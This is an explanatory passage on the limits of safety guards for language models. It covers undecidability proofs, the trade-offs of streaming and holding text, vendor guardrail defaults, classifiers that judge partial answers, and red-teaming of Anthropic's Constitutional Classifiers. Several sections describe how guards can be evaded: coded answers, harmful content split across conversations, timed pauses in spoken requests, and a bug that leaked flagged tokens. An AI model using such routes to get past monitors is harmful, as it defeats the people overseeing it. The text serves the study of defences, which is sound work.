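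The proof applies to any guard that a computer can run, including a language model. Amer and colleagues show that a guard that can make random choices but always reaches a verdict is still wrong at least half the time on some output. They also show that for any policy with infinitely many forbidden texts, no algorithm can tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. People can still prove particular guards sound, such as one that blocks everything.

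A developer who does without the guard and tries to build a model that never writes a harmful program faces a form of the same obstacle. For any model that outputs only safe programs, there are infinitely many other safe programs it cannot output.

Fullness is a strong assumption, and no model with a length limit satisfies it. But the impossibility also follows from a weaker assumption. For the hospital's rule, it is enough that the model can output every program of the form used in the halting argument, with the deletion added at the end.

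*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that some harmful prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails. But the unprovable statements in its proof are about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt. A guard can recognise a forbidden prompt without knowing this length, so the argument supports its conclusion less strongly than Amer and colleagues' theorem supports theirs.

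### Why waiting does not help

The guard in Theorem 1 receives the complete output, and nobody sees any of it before the verdict. Streaming therefore cannot be the source of this limit. Streaming has a limit of its own, that a guard which releases text as it arrives can enforce only prefix-closed rules exactly, but that limit disappears when the guard may wait. The difference is clear from two of the earlier rules and the new one:

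| Rule | Exact guard that releases text as it arrives? | Exact guard that waits for the whole text? |
|---|---|---|
| No run of sixteen digits | Yes | Yes |
| Every dose is followed by its maximum | No | Yes |
| No program that ever deletes a patient record | No | No |

Amer and colleagues also consider a monitor that reads each character as the model writes it and must intervene before the finished text reaches its recipient. If the policy on finished texts is undecidable, no such monitor is exact, because at the moment of delivery it must decide whether the finished text complies, just as a guard must. This limit applies to judging a program from its text. A monitor that intercepts the deletion when the running program attempts it does not need to predict anything.

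### From banned phrases to effects on a reader

Rules about the form of a text are usually decidable. Amer and colleagues' example is a list of banned phrasings, which can be infinite as long as a finite automaton can recognise them. Some rules that need more than a finite automaton are also decidable, such as the rule that every opening bracket has a matching closing one.

Truth is harder to check, even in arithmetic. Consider statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Suppose a guard blocked every false statement of this kind and passed every true one. A program could then go through all the statements and print those that pass, producing a complete list of the true ones. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this, so no such guard exists. If the statements may use addition but not multiplication,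 however, an algorithm can decide whether each one is true.

This result doesn't cover a rule against false medical statements. Whether an algorithm could enforce that rule exactly depends on how we define a false medical statement, and medical truth has no definition as precise as the one for arithmetic truth.

For programs, the hospital's rule is one case of Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Amer and colleagues prove a version for rules that depend only on the actions a program performs. Under such a rule, two programs that always perform the same actions either both follow the rule or both break it. Every rule of this kind is undecidable unless it forbids all programs or none, so "never send data over the network" and "write only to this folder" are both undecidable.

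The proof generalises the earlier construction. If the rule permits a program that never performs any action, we can take any program the rule forbids and build a new one that silently runs an arbitrary program and, if that program stops, behaves like the forbidden one. The new program is forbidden if the arbitrary program stops and permitted if it runs forever, so deciding the rule would solve the halting problem. If the rule forbids the inactive program instead, the same argument works with a permitted program in place of the forbidden one. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result, so Amer and colleagues needed a version for actions.

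In the last case, text does harm through its reader. Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient with unlimited time and memory who follows exactly any program that a message describes. For this recipient, deciding whether a message leads to a harmful action is as hard as deciding whether a program does, so no exact guard exists.

No human reader fits this description, because people misread instructions, get tired and refuse. Amer and colleagues state that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion", and add that reading documents and being vulnerable to instructions hidden in them is not enough to make an AI agent fit the description. So the theorem does not establish that a rule such as "never write anything that would lead a reader to hurt someone" is undecidable, but it also gives no reason to think that an exact guard for that rule exists.

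### When the guard knows less than the reader

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had applied Rice's theorem to language models three years earlier in *LLM Censorship*. They distinguished syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern what it means. They argued that a semantic rule can be undecidable because models can write programs. They also acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are finite.

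Glukhov and colleagues therefore added a result for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answers when asked, that the reader may know how to decode them, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden as the original. A guard that does not know which codes the reader knows cannot tell an innocent text from a coded forbidden one. They conclude that the only consistent rules are to forbid everything or to permit everything.

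The result of Glukhov and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Amer and colleagues, which allows exact guards for outputs of limited length, because the two concern different kinds of policy. Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on the reader. The same poem may be harmless to one person and a coded message to another.

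The conclusion is so extreme because the theorem allows the reader to know any code, including one chosen after the fact to turn a given poem into a given forbidden text. Such a code would already contain the forbidden information, so the reader would learn nothing from the poem. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers usually cannot predict the model's output and need a code that works without that knowledge. They also say the result does not hold for a guard that examines the request together with the answer. A guard that examines only the output may still miss content that its recipient can recover, which is a serious practical problem.

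Outputs that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. If a model reveals four digits of a card number in each of four separate conversations, no answer breaks a rule against sixteen-digit numbers, but the reader ends up with the whole number. Similarly, each part of a malicious program may have ordinary uses. An exact guard for single answers would correctly allow each one, so it would not prevent the harm. Preventing it requires a rule about collections of answers and a guard with access to all of them.

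This argument also has limits. The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this is not always realistic. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user who could put those letters in the right order would already know the text.

### Finite outputs and the cost of checking

Every deployed model has a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard therefore always exists in principle, because a table could list every possible text with its correct verdict. But the correct verdict can be unknown. For the Goldbach program, nobody knew which of the two possible entries was correct when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared. The table would also be far too large to build.

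Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a maximum length and produce the exact guard for it. If one could, the policy would be decidable, because anyone could judge a text of any length by producing the guard for that length and running it. They add that this doesn't make the guard for any particular length unavailable or mean that it requires much computation. Someone may find a good one by other means.

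Limiting how long a program may run helps more than limiting the length of its code. The rule "never output a program that deletes a record within its first million steps" is decidable, because the guard can run the program in isolation for a million steps and see whether it deletes a record. Pérez-Acle proves that no guard can get the answer faster for every program by reading the code instead.

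The proof uses a program that runs a built-in copy of the guard on its own code. If the verdict is "pass", the program deletes a record, and if the verdict is "block", it does nothing. If the guard decides well before the time limit, the program has enough time left to make the verdict wrong. A guard that is always correct must therefore run on this program for about as long as the limit allows. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, and only the checker that simulated the full running time correctly judged the program built against it.

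For output delivered in real time, the time an exact check takes matters as much as undecidability. If staff may run the assistant's programs for an hour, a guard that determines exactly whether a program will do harm within that hour may need about an hour to check a few lines of code before releasing them. A guard that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study more directly how much computation filtering requires. They ask whether a developer can always make an untrusted model safe by adding efficient external filters, without access to the model's internal workings. A filter is efficient, in the usual technical sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their main results assume that time-lock puzzles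 exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, even on many processors at once.

Under this assumption, they prove two main results:

- **Filters on prompts:** for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.
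- **Filters on outputs:** for any model with sufficiently varied outputs, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm by which its outputs are harmful, such that no efficient filter can tell its outputs from those of the original. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model.

Amer and colleagues point out that an exact filter can still exist in these cases, but it may be far too slow to use, so undecidability is not the only obstacle to exact filtering.

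Both results show that certain models exist, but not that anyone has deployed one. Ball and colleagues designed the models for the proofs and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived. For the result about outputs, they also designed the standard of harm. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the results don't affect a rule against card numbers. But they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

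They conclude that developers cannot achieve safety through external filters alone. The theorems support this as a statement about all possible models, because no general method of building efficient filters will work for every one. Whether filters alone could be enough for a particular model and rule remains open.

The cryptographic assumption could also be false. The construction relies on a puzzle related to RSA encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have announced mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, without naming the algorithms. If the assumption were false, the proofs would no longer apply, but that alone would not give anyone an efficient filter.

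### How often an inexact guard must fail

A guard that makes infinitely many errors may still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum on a guard's average error. However a model's outputs are distributed, some finite collection of texts accounts for, say, more than 99.9 percent of them. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in a thousand uses. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones.

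Building the guard is harder, because someone must know which texts in the collection are permitted. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can determine this for every collection. The guard's average performance also applies only to the assumed distribution of outputs, and an attacker will look for outputs that the guard misjudges.

Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises in 2.2 million randomly generated programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent of them eventually performed the forbidden action. A test that ran each program for only eight steps missed none of the harmful programs with four instructions, but 30.2 percent of those with 24. Among these longest programs, the share missed fell to 2.9 percent at 16 steps and 0.2 percent at 32. At 64 steps the test missed two programs in the entire sample, and from 128 steps onwards it missed none.

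Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". The evidence comes only from random sequences of simple instructions, which differ greatly from the programs people request from a language model. Real programs often wait for a date or an event before they act, and a short test would miss whatever they do afterwards.

### Narrowing what the model may write

A developer can also restore decidability by restricting which programs are allowed. If the guard can calculate from a program's text the maximum number of steps the program will take, it can run the program for that long and check what it does. Restricting the format alone does not restore decidability, because a grammar for a general-purpose programming language still allows the Goldbach program.

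Several established systems rely on such restrictions. Pérez-Acle lists the verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Ethereum limits the computation that each transaction may use. Proof-carrying code requires the supplier of each program to find and include a proof of its safety that a machine can check.

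These systems avoid the impossibility because they do not try to sort every program correctly. According to Pérez-Acle, a guard instead needs a decidable set that contains every program it must pass and no forbidden ones. The guard can then block other safe programs without violating its guarantee. The hospital could list the queries that its staff need, confirm that each one only reads records, and have the guard pass only those. This guard would be sound, and the supplier could say exactly what gets through.

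The share of safe programs that a restriction rejects depends on how crude the restriction is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine in a very simple class and applied a rule that rejects any machine containing a forbidden operation, even one the machine would never reach. The rule never admitted a harmful machine. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

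## What does it cost to hold text back until it has been checked?

A guard can compare a database query with a hospital's approved list almost instantly, but it needs the whole query first, so the user sees nothing until the query is complete. Guards that judge meaning also take time to run, and the application can either make the user wait for the result or show the text before the check finishes. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period when unchecked text is visible an exposure window.

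### Five ways to deliver an answer

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, each sentence has 25 tokens, and each check takes 300 milliseconds. The model then takes 12 seconds to write the answer and half a second to write each sentence.

| Delivery | First words appear after | Unchecked text the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.3 seconds | none |
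| Hold each chunk of 200 tokens | 4.3 seconds | none |
| Hold each sentence while the model writes the next | 0.8 seconds | none |
| Show text at once and check each sentence in parallel | almost no time | up to 40 tokens |
| Show text at once and retract it after a bad verdict | almost no time | up to 40 tokens, until the application deletes them |

The model writes 15 tokens in 300 milliseconds, so a parallel check lets at least 15 more tokens reach the reader, even if it starts as soon as a forbidden phrase appears. If the check starts only at the end of the sentence, a phrase at the beginning stays visible while the rest of the sentence arrives, which brings the total to 40 tokens.

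All three ways of holding text deliver the last word after about 12.3 seconds, as long as the guard checks one piece while the model writes the next. Holding text one sentence at a time therefore removes most of the initial wait without delaying the end. But it takes 24 checks instead of one, and the guard runs 23 of them on an unfinished answer.

### What vendors promise

OpenAI's guardrail software by default holds back the whole answer until the checks finish. The company describes this as "complete safety", which is too strong because the user still sees anything the checks miss. Developers can also request moderation scores with an answer from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI sends the scores only after the full output is available. An application that streams the answer can therefore use them only to retract text it has already shown.

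Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. By default, the service buffers text, filters it and releases it in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Customers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which sends every token immediately and filters in the background. Microsoft guarantees that it will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is about 250 tokens at four characters per token, or five seconds of output at the illustrative speed. The guarantee cannot cover violations that the filter fails to recognise.

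In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags nearly 1,000 characters that the service has already sent. Microsoft warns that text flagged after it is sent may fall outside its copyright commitment to customers, so the faster mode can also carry legal risk.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar choice in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that come after a detected violation. The asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as a patient's name, presumably because software has to replace it before the user receives the text. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default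 interval of 50 characters between checks. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit has the opposite default. Once a developer turns on streaming with output checks, the client receives each chunk of 200 tokens before the guard checks it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* warns that if the guard then blocks the chunk, "the user has already received the tokens". A developer can change one setting so that the guard checks each chunk first.

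NVIDIA's documents differ on how much time is saved by the default setting, which shows text before checking it. In the configuration guide, the software collects 200 tokens before releasing any, whether it shows or checks them first. The default would then save only the time of the check, so the user would wait 4 seconds instead of 4.3 and receive 200 unchecked tokens. In NVIDIA's blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer*, tokens reach the user as the model generates them and the check begins once 200 have accumulated, so the first words would appear almost at once. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to deal with objectionable text that the user has already received.

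Chunks also limit what a guard can detect. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but may miss violations that cross a boundary. The toolkit adds the last 50 tokens of each chunk to the next check, so with 200-token chunks the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. If two statements are forbidden only in combination, and one appears at token 100 and the other at token 300, no check includes both, even if every chunk is checked before release. Frost's monitor avoids this problem by carrying its state through the whole answer, but it handles only simple patterns.

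### Taking text back

Microsoft advises customers who choose the faster mode to remove flagged text from the screen. This can work because people read much more slowly than models write. At four words a second, a reader needs about three seconds to read the 15 tokens that appear during a 300-millisecond check. Someone reading from the top also falls further behind as the answer grows, so the application may delete a violation near the end before the reader reaches it.

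None of this supports a guarantee, because readers skip ahead, and they have not yet fallen behind the stream when a violation appears in the first line. A user who wants the forbidden material can also record the stream as it arrives. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) therefore treats harmful text that a system displays and later withdraws as leaked.

### Holding one sentence at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guard that checks one sentence while the model writes the next:

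1. The model writes the first sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. While the model writes the second sentence, the guard reads the user's request and the first sentence.
3. If the guard passes the first sentence, the application displays it. The guard then reads the request and the first two sentences while the model writes the third.
4. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the application stops the model and withholds the sentence under review and everything after it.

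The guard rereads the answer from the beginning each time, so it doesn't lose earlier context as a fixed window does.

Most guards learn from complete answers and may judge unfinished ones poorly. Yu and colleagues therefore built StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut answers at sentence boundaries and labelled each part by how much evidence of harm it contained, taking more samples around the sentence where harm first appears. They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model on full conversations, followed by a mixture of full and partial ones.

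On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a version trained only on full conversations caught 61.3 percent of harmful answers within two sentences. Adding partial answers to the training data raised this to 88.7 percent.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5 percent of harmful answers within two sentences and 97.4 percent within six. It also wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe answers at some point, which would interrupt those answers in use. This rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benchmarks concentrate on sensitive subjects. When given complete answers, SentGuard had an average F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 88.7 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for the best of the other six guards.

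Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful sentence, so the 90.5 percent is not the share of harmful answers that SentGuard would stop before the user saw any harm. If the guard flags an answer at the second sentence, the application has already displayed the first. On StreamSafe's test set, SentGuard flagged only 54.6 percent of harmful answers at the first sentence. Some of the remaining answers probably began with a harmless sentence, but the figures do not show how many.

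Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying test answers as simulated streams. The average answer had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model waited for every check, the delays would add up to 576 milliseconds. When checking and writing ran in parallel, the total delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because every check except the last finished while the model was writing the next piece. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than each piece could be checked, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

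These figures measure the delay in completing an answer. The user also waits for the first piece, which takes about a fifth of a second for ten tokens at 50 tokens a second. The simulation uses average lengths and times, so it does not show what happens when the guard's server is busy. The software finds sentence boundaries by punctuation, so it may find none for many lines in a table or computer program.

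Stopping early also saves computation. Depending on the benchmark, SentGuard first flagged a harmful answer as unsafe after 5 to 27 percent of its text, and stopping there saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens.

### Live speech

An application cannot remove a word the user has already heard. Conversation also leaves little time for a check. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds for Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. The illustrative check of 300 milliseconds would take nearly twice as long, and any time spent holding a sentence would add to the delay.

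OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a guard in the company's voice-agent software that reads a transcript of the model's speech, by default every 100 characters and again at the end. OpenAI chose periodic checks over checking every word to keep the conversation fast. Speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript, so the guard can "often" stop unsafe speech before the user hears it.

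At the illustrative speed, the model generates 100 characters in about half a second, and the guard finishes checking them 0.3 seconds later. Someone speaking 150 words a minute says two words in those 0.8 seconds, but takes almost seven seconds to say all 100 characters. The guard can catch most violations in time, but not one in the first two words. A slow check or a late transcript would let more through. If a model generates speech only as fast as it plays, the guard has no extra time to check ahead of playback.

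The application must also be able to stop audio that has already reached the user's device. When a user interrupts, one of OpenAI's two main connection types clears the unplayed audio automatically, while the other requires the developer to stop playback. The release boundary for speech can be the loudspeaker rather than the network only if the application controls the player.

A developer can avoid the race by separating the steps. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a chain in which software transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes an answer, and another model speaks the answer only after the application has approved it. The guard has as much time to check the answer as it would if the application were holding back a complete written answer, but the user waits in silence.

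Models that listen and speak at once can also begin answering before the user has finished, so a guard may lack the full request as well as the full answer. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Intent Arrives Late*, tested four such models with 98 pairs of spoken requests. Both requests in a pair began with the same ambiguous words, then one continued harmlessly and the other harmfully. With no added pause, the models began speaking before the requests diverged in at most 4 percent of sessions, but adding a 1.5-second pause just before that point raised the share to between 36 and 96 percent.

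The pause also made three of the models more willing to help with harmful requests, while their willingness to help with harmless ones barely changed. PersonaPlex, for example, engaged with 74 percent of harmful requests, up from 60 percent. The fourth model, FLM-Audio, became less willing to help with either kind. In a smaller test with 25 of the pairs, a pause of the same length after the revealing words caused almost no premature responses.

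An automated judge scored the answers and counted even a clarifying question as engagement if the model asked it in order to proceed. The results are therefore evidence of a change in the models' willingness to engage, not of how much harmful information they gave.

### Rules that depend on later words

A guard must hold text until it has seen the words that determine whether the text breaks a rule. The card-number rule requires waiting for only one extra character, but the rule that every dose must be followed by its maximum can require a longer wait. Suppose the assistant writes, "Take 20 mg. Call a nurse if you feel dizzy. The maximum is 40 mg." A guard on SentGuard's schedule has to judge the first sentence before the assistant has written the third, so it cannot enforce this rule exactly.

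An edit automaton can ensure that the user never sees a dose without its maximum, if it recognises every dose and every maximum. It holds back each dose and the text after it until the maximum arrives. If the maximum comes 50 tokens after the dose, the user waits one second. Answers without doses are not delayed. In the worst case, a dose appears at token 100 and its maximum never comes, so the user waits ten seconds for the rest of the answer and does not receive it.

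### When the verdict is wrong

More time gives a guard more evidence, but it can still be wrong. If a guard would approve a forbidden answer even after checking all of it, holding the answer back only delays its release.

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted the harmful frames a viewer would see when a generator releases a five-second clip of 81 frames in chunks. Without a guard, unsafe prompts led to an average of 46.25 harmful frames per clip. When a video-analysing model checked every chunk before release, the average fell to 0.91, but about one clip in ten still showed at least one harmful frame. Since the viewer saw nothing before a verdict, wrong verdicts caused all the remaining exposure.

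Checking every chunk also took a lot of computation, so Cao and colleagues tried a lighter first test that used the generator's internal state to pick out suspicious chunks and sent only those to the video-analysing model. This reduced the frames the model examined from 80.1 to 5.3 per harmless clip, but exposure rose to 2.35 frames. When chunks were chosen at random with the same amount of computation, exposure was 37.20 frames. Using the two tests together can never be safer than checking every chunk with the same model.

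Even the 0.91 figure is probably too low. Cao and colleagues counted a chunk as harmful if any of five automatic detectors flagged it, and one of the five was the video-analysing model under test. They also asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks without seeing the detectors' results. Together, the detectors had caught only 82.8 percent of the harm these people recognised.

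## How well do trained classifiers judge text that is still being written?

Guards that judge meaning are mostly classifiers, which learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The labels usually describe complete answers, but a guard on a stream has to judge the part written so far. For example, an answer about the drug with a 40 mg limit might begin "Take 400 mg a day". The complete answer would be labelled harmful if it continued "for two weeks", but harmless if it continued "and you will damage your liver", because it would then be a warning.

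Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that if a harmless opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless answers, training on whole-answer labels pushes the classifier towards giving that opening a 0.5 probability of harm. A guard that checks after every token also has hundreds of chances to be wrong, and one false alarm can stop a harmless answer.

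*From Judgment to Interference* reports results for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on complete answers. When the model judged complete answers, it caught 92 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless ones. When it judged partial answers as they grew, those rates rose to 98 percent and 37 percent.

### Labelling every word

To address this, they built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with labels for individual words. A language model first labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. Only about a third of the words in the harmful answers received a harmful label.

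The rule is crude and marks "glass" and "water" as harmful in "Take 400 mg with a glass of water". The researchers accept that it misses nuances, but they chose it because two more sophisticated methods gave worse labels.

The Streaming Content Monitor, a guard trained on these labels, scores each token as it arrives. During training it also scores the complete answer, with a penalty if the answer looks harmful but none of its tokens do. This trains the monitor to give token scores that reflect where an answer is heading. In use, the monitor stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, k.

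The researchers report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a guard needs both to score well. Averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, the largest monitor scored 97.5 percent, compared with 78.6 for the classifier that had learned from complete answers and judged prefixes. On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens.

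Raising k makes the monitor wait for more evidence. As k increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. If the application shows each token immediately, a larger k also lets more harmful words reach the reader before the monitor stops the output. The test answers also came from FineHarm, so the scores may be lower on text from elsewhere.

### Finding the first unsafe token

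Alibaba's Qwen team looked for the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team labelled the training data for its streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream:

1. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models write continuations.
2. A guard that reads complete answers judges the results. The prefix becomes a suspect if at least 85 percent of them are unsafe or controversial.
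3. Another model judges the prefix as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
4. The first token at which both tests indicate harm is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the unsafe label, and earlier ones count as safe.

The third step is necessary because a model that tends to write harmful text may do so after almost any opening.

Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe, and its "strict" setting treats controversial text as unsafe. Yu and colleagues, who built the sentence-level guard SentGuard, argue that token-level verdicts are unstable because fragments carry little meaning. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces this instability by acting only when it flags two tokens in a row.

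The Qwen team's streaming guard scored about two points of F1 lower, on average, than the team's guard for complete answers. To test the streaming guard's timing, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers. In nearly 86 percent of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. The team had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

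The guard was slower on answers that included the model's reasoning, which is often long and unstructured. It detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of these cases.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, built by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts how harmful the answer is likely to become. For a request x and a prefix y, the guard learns to estimate

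V(x, y) = the average harm score of the complete answers that are likely to follow from y

StreamGuard learns to predict how harmful the continuations of a prefix will be on average. To produce its training targets, four language models each wrote four continuations per prefix, and an existing guard scored the 16 results. If 12 continuations of "Take 400 mg a day" were harmful and scored 1, and the other 4 were harmless and scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard can therefore stop an answer before it contains anything forbidden, and its training doesn't require labels for the exact point where a text becomes harmful.

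Kavumba and colleagues tested it on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence and late if it came afterwards. They counted an answer that was never flagged as a miss. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on harmless answers that contain alarming words.

| Measure | StreamGuard, 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict |
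|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5 | 95.9 |
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on harmless answers | 4.5% | 4.6% |

Every answer in the timing test is unsafe, so precision is always 100 percent, and a guard that blocked everything would get an F1 score of 100. These scores therefore can't show whether a guard blocks too much. The false-alarm test shows that StreamGuard did not gain its lead by blocking more. The two guards averaged 81.9 and 80.4 across six benchmarks of complete answers, and most of those benchmarks also include harmless answers.

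A flag counts as "on time" even if it comes on the last word of an unsafe sentence, so it protects the user only if the application holds each sentence until it ends. In 91 percent of the answers, the opening sentence is unsafe, so the test contains few answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later, which are the hardest for a guard on a stream to catch.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8 percent of the unsafe answers on time when a Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9 percent when a Qwen model did. If the model behind a product behaves differently from the models that wrote the continuations, StreamGuard may misjudge whether its answers will become unsafe.

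No forecast resolves the ambiguity in "Take 400 mg a day", since either ending may follow. A better one only makes errors rarer.

### Trading false alarms for misses

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, trained a guard using only whole-answer labels. After each pass through the training data, they estimated where the harm began in each harmful answer by looking at where the guard's score had risen. The next pass used these estimates as its targets.

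On one test set, a guard trained with unrefined whole-answer labels produced 137 false alarms and 10 misses, while one trained with the refined targets produced 38 false alarms and 31 misses. The refined targets raised F1 from 87.7 to 93.6, but the guard let through about three times as many harmful answers. That trade-off might suit a customer-service company but not a hospital that fears an overdose more than an interrupted answer.

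Wei and colleagues also compared their guard, ADTGuard, with others after training them on data from each of five benchmarks. ADTGuard had the best streaming F1 on four of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the fifth. The best score ranged from 78 to 94 across the benchmarks, so a single accuracy figure for a guard means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. ADTGuard added 2.33 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a 19-second answer by about 12 percent.

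### Guards under attack

Benchmarks use answers collected in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing a request until it gets through. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that streaming guards often become less reliable under such attacks, known as jailbreaks. To measure this, developers pay people to attack their systems, which is called red-teaming.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guard Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution" of rules describing permitted and restricted content, then used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the request, and another evaluated the answer as it was generated, predicting at each token whether the complete answer would be harmful.

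Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but some extracted harmful information.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95 percent of test attacks, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

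An error in the software surrounding the classifier let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Because of this error, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Reading the request with the answer

Further testing showed that attackers could disguise a request and its answer so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility result for coded answers does not cover this kind of classifier.

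The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers used a cascade of two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic, to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the first stage can be very sensitive.

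The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. These are the many thousands of numbers the model computes for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

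A probe that reacted to every token would often raise false alarms over a single word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, and used a running average in operation. They also changed the training formula so that the tokens with the highest harm scores count most. A low score on a harmless opening then brings almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful, while a confident false alarm brings a large one. As a result, training no longer pushes the probe's scores towards 0.5.

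When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier did.

Red-teamers attacked all four versions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

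| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals of live traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
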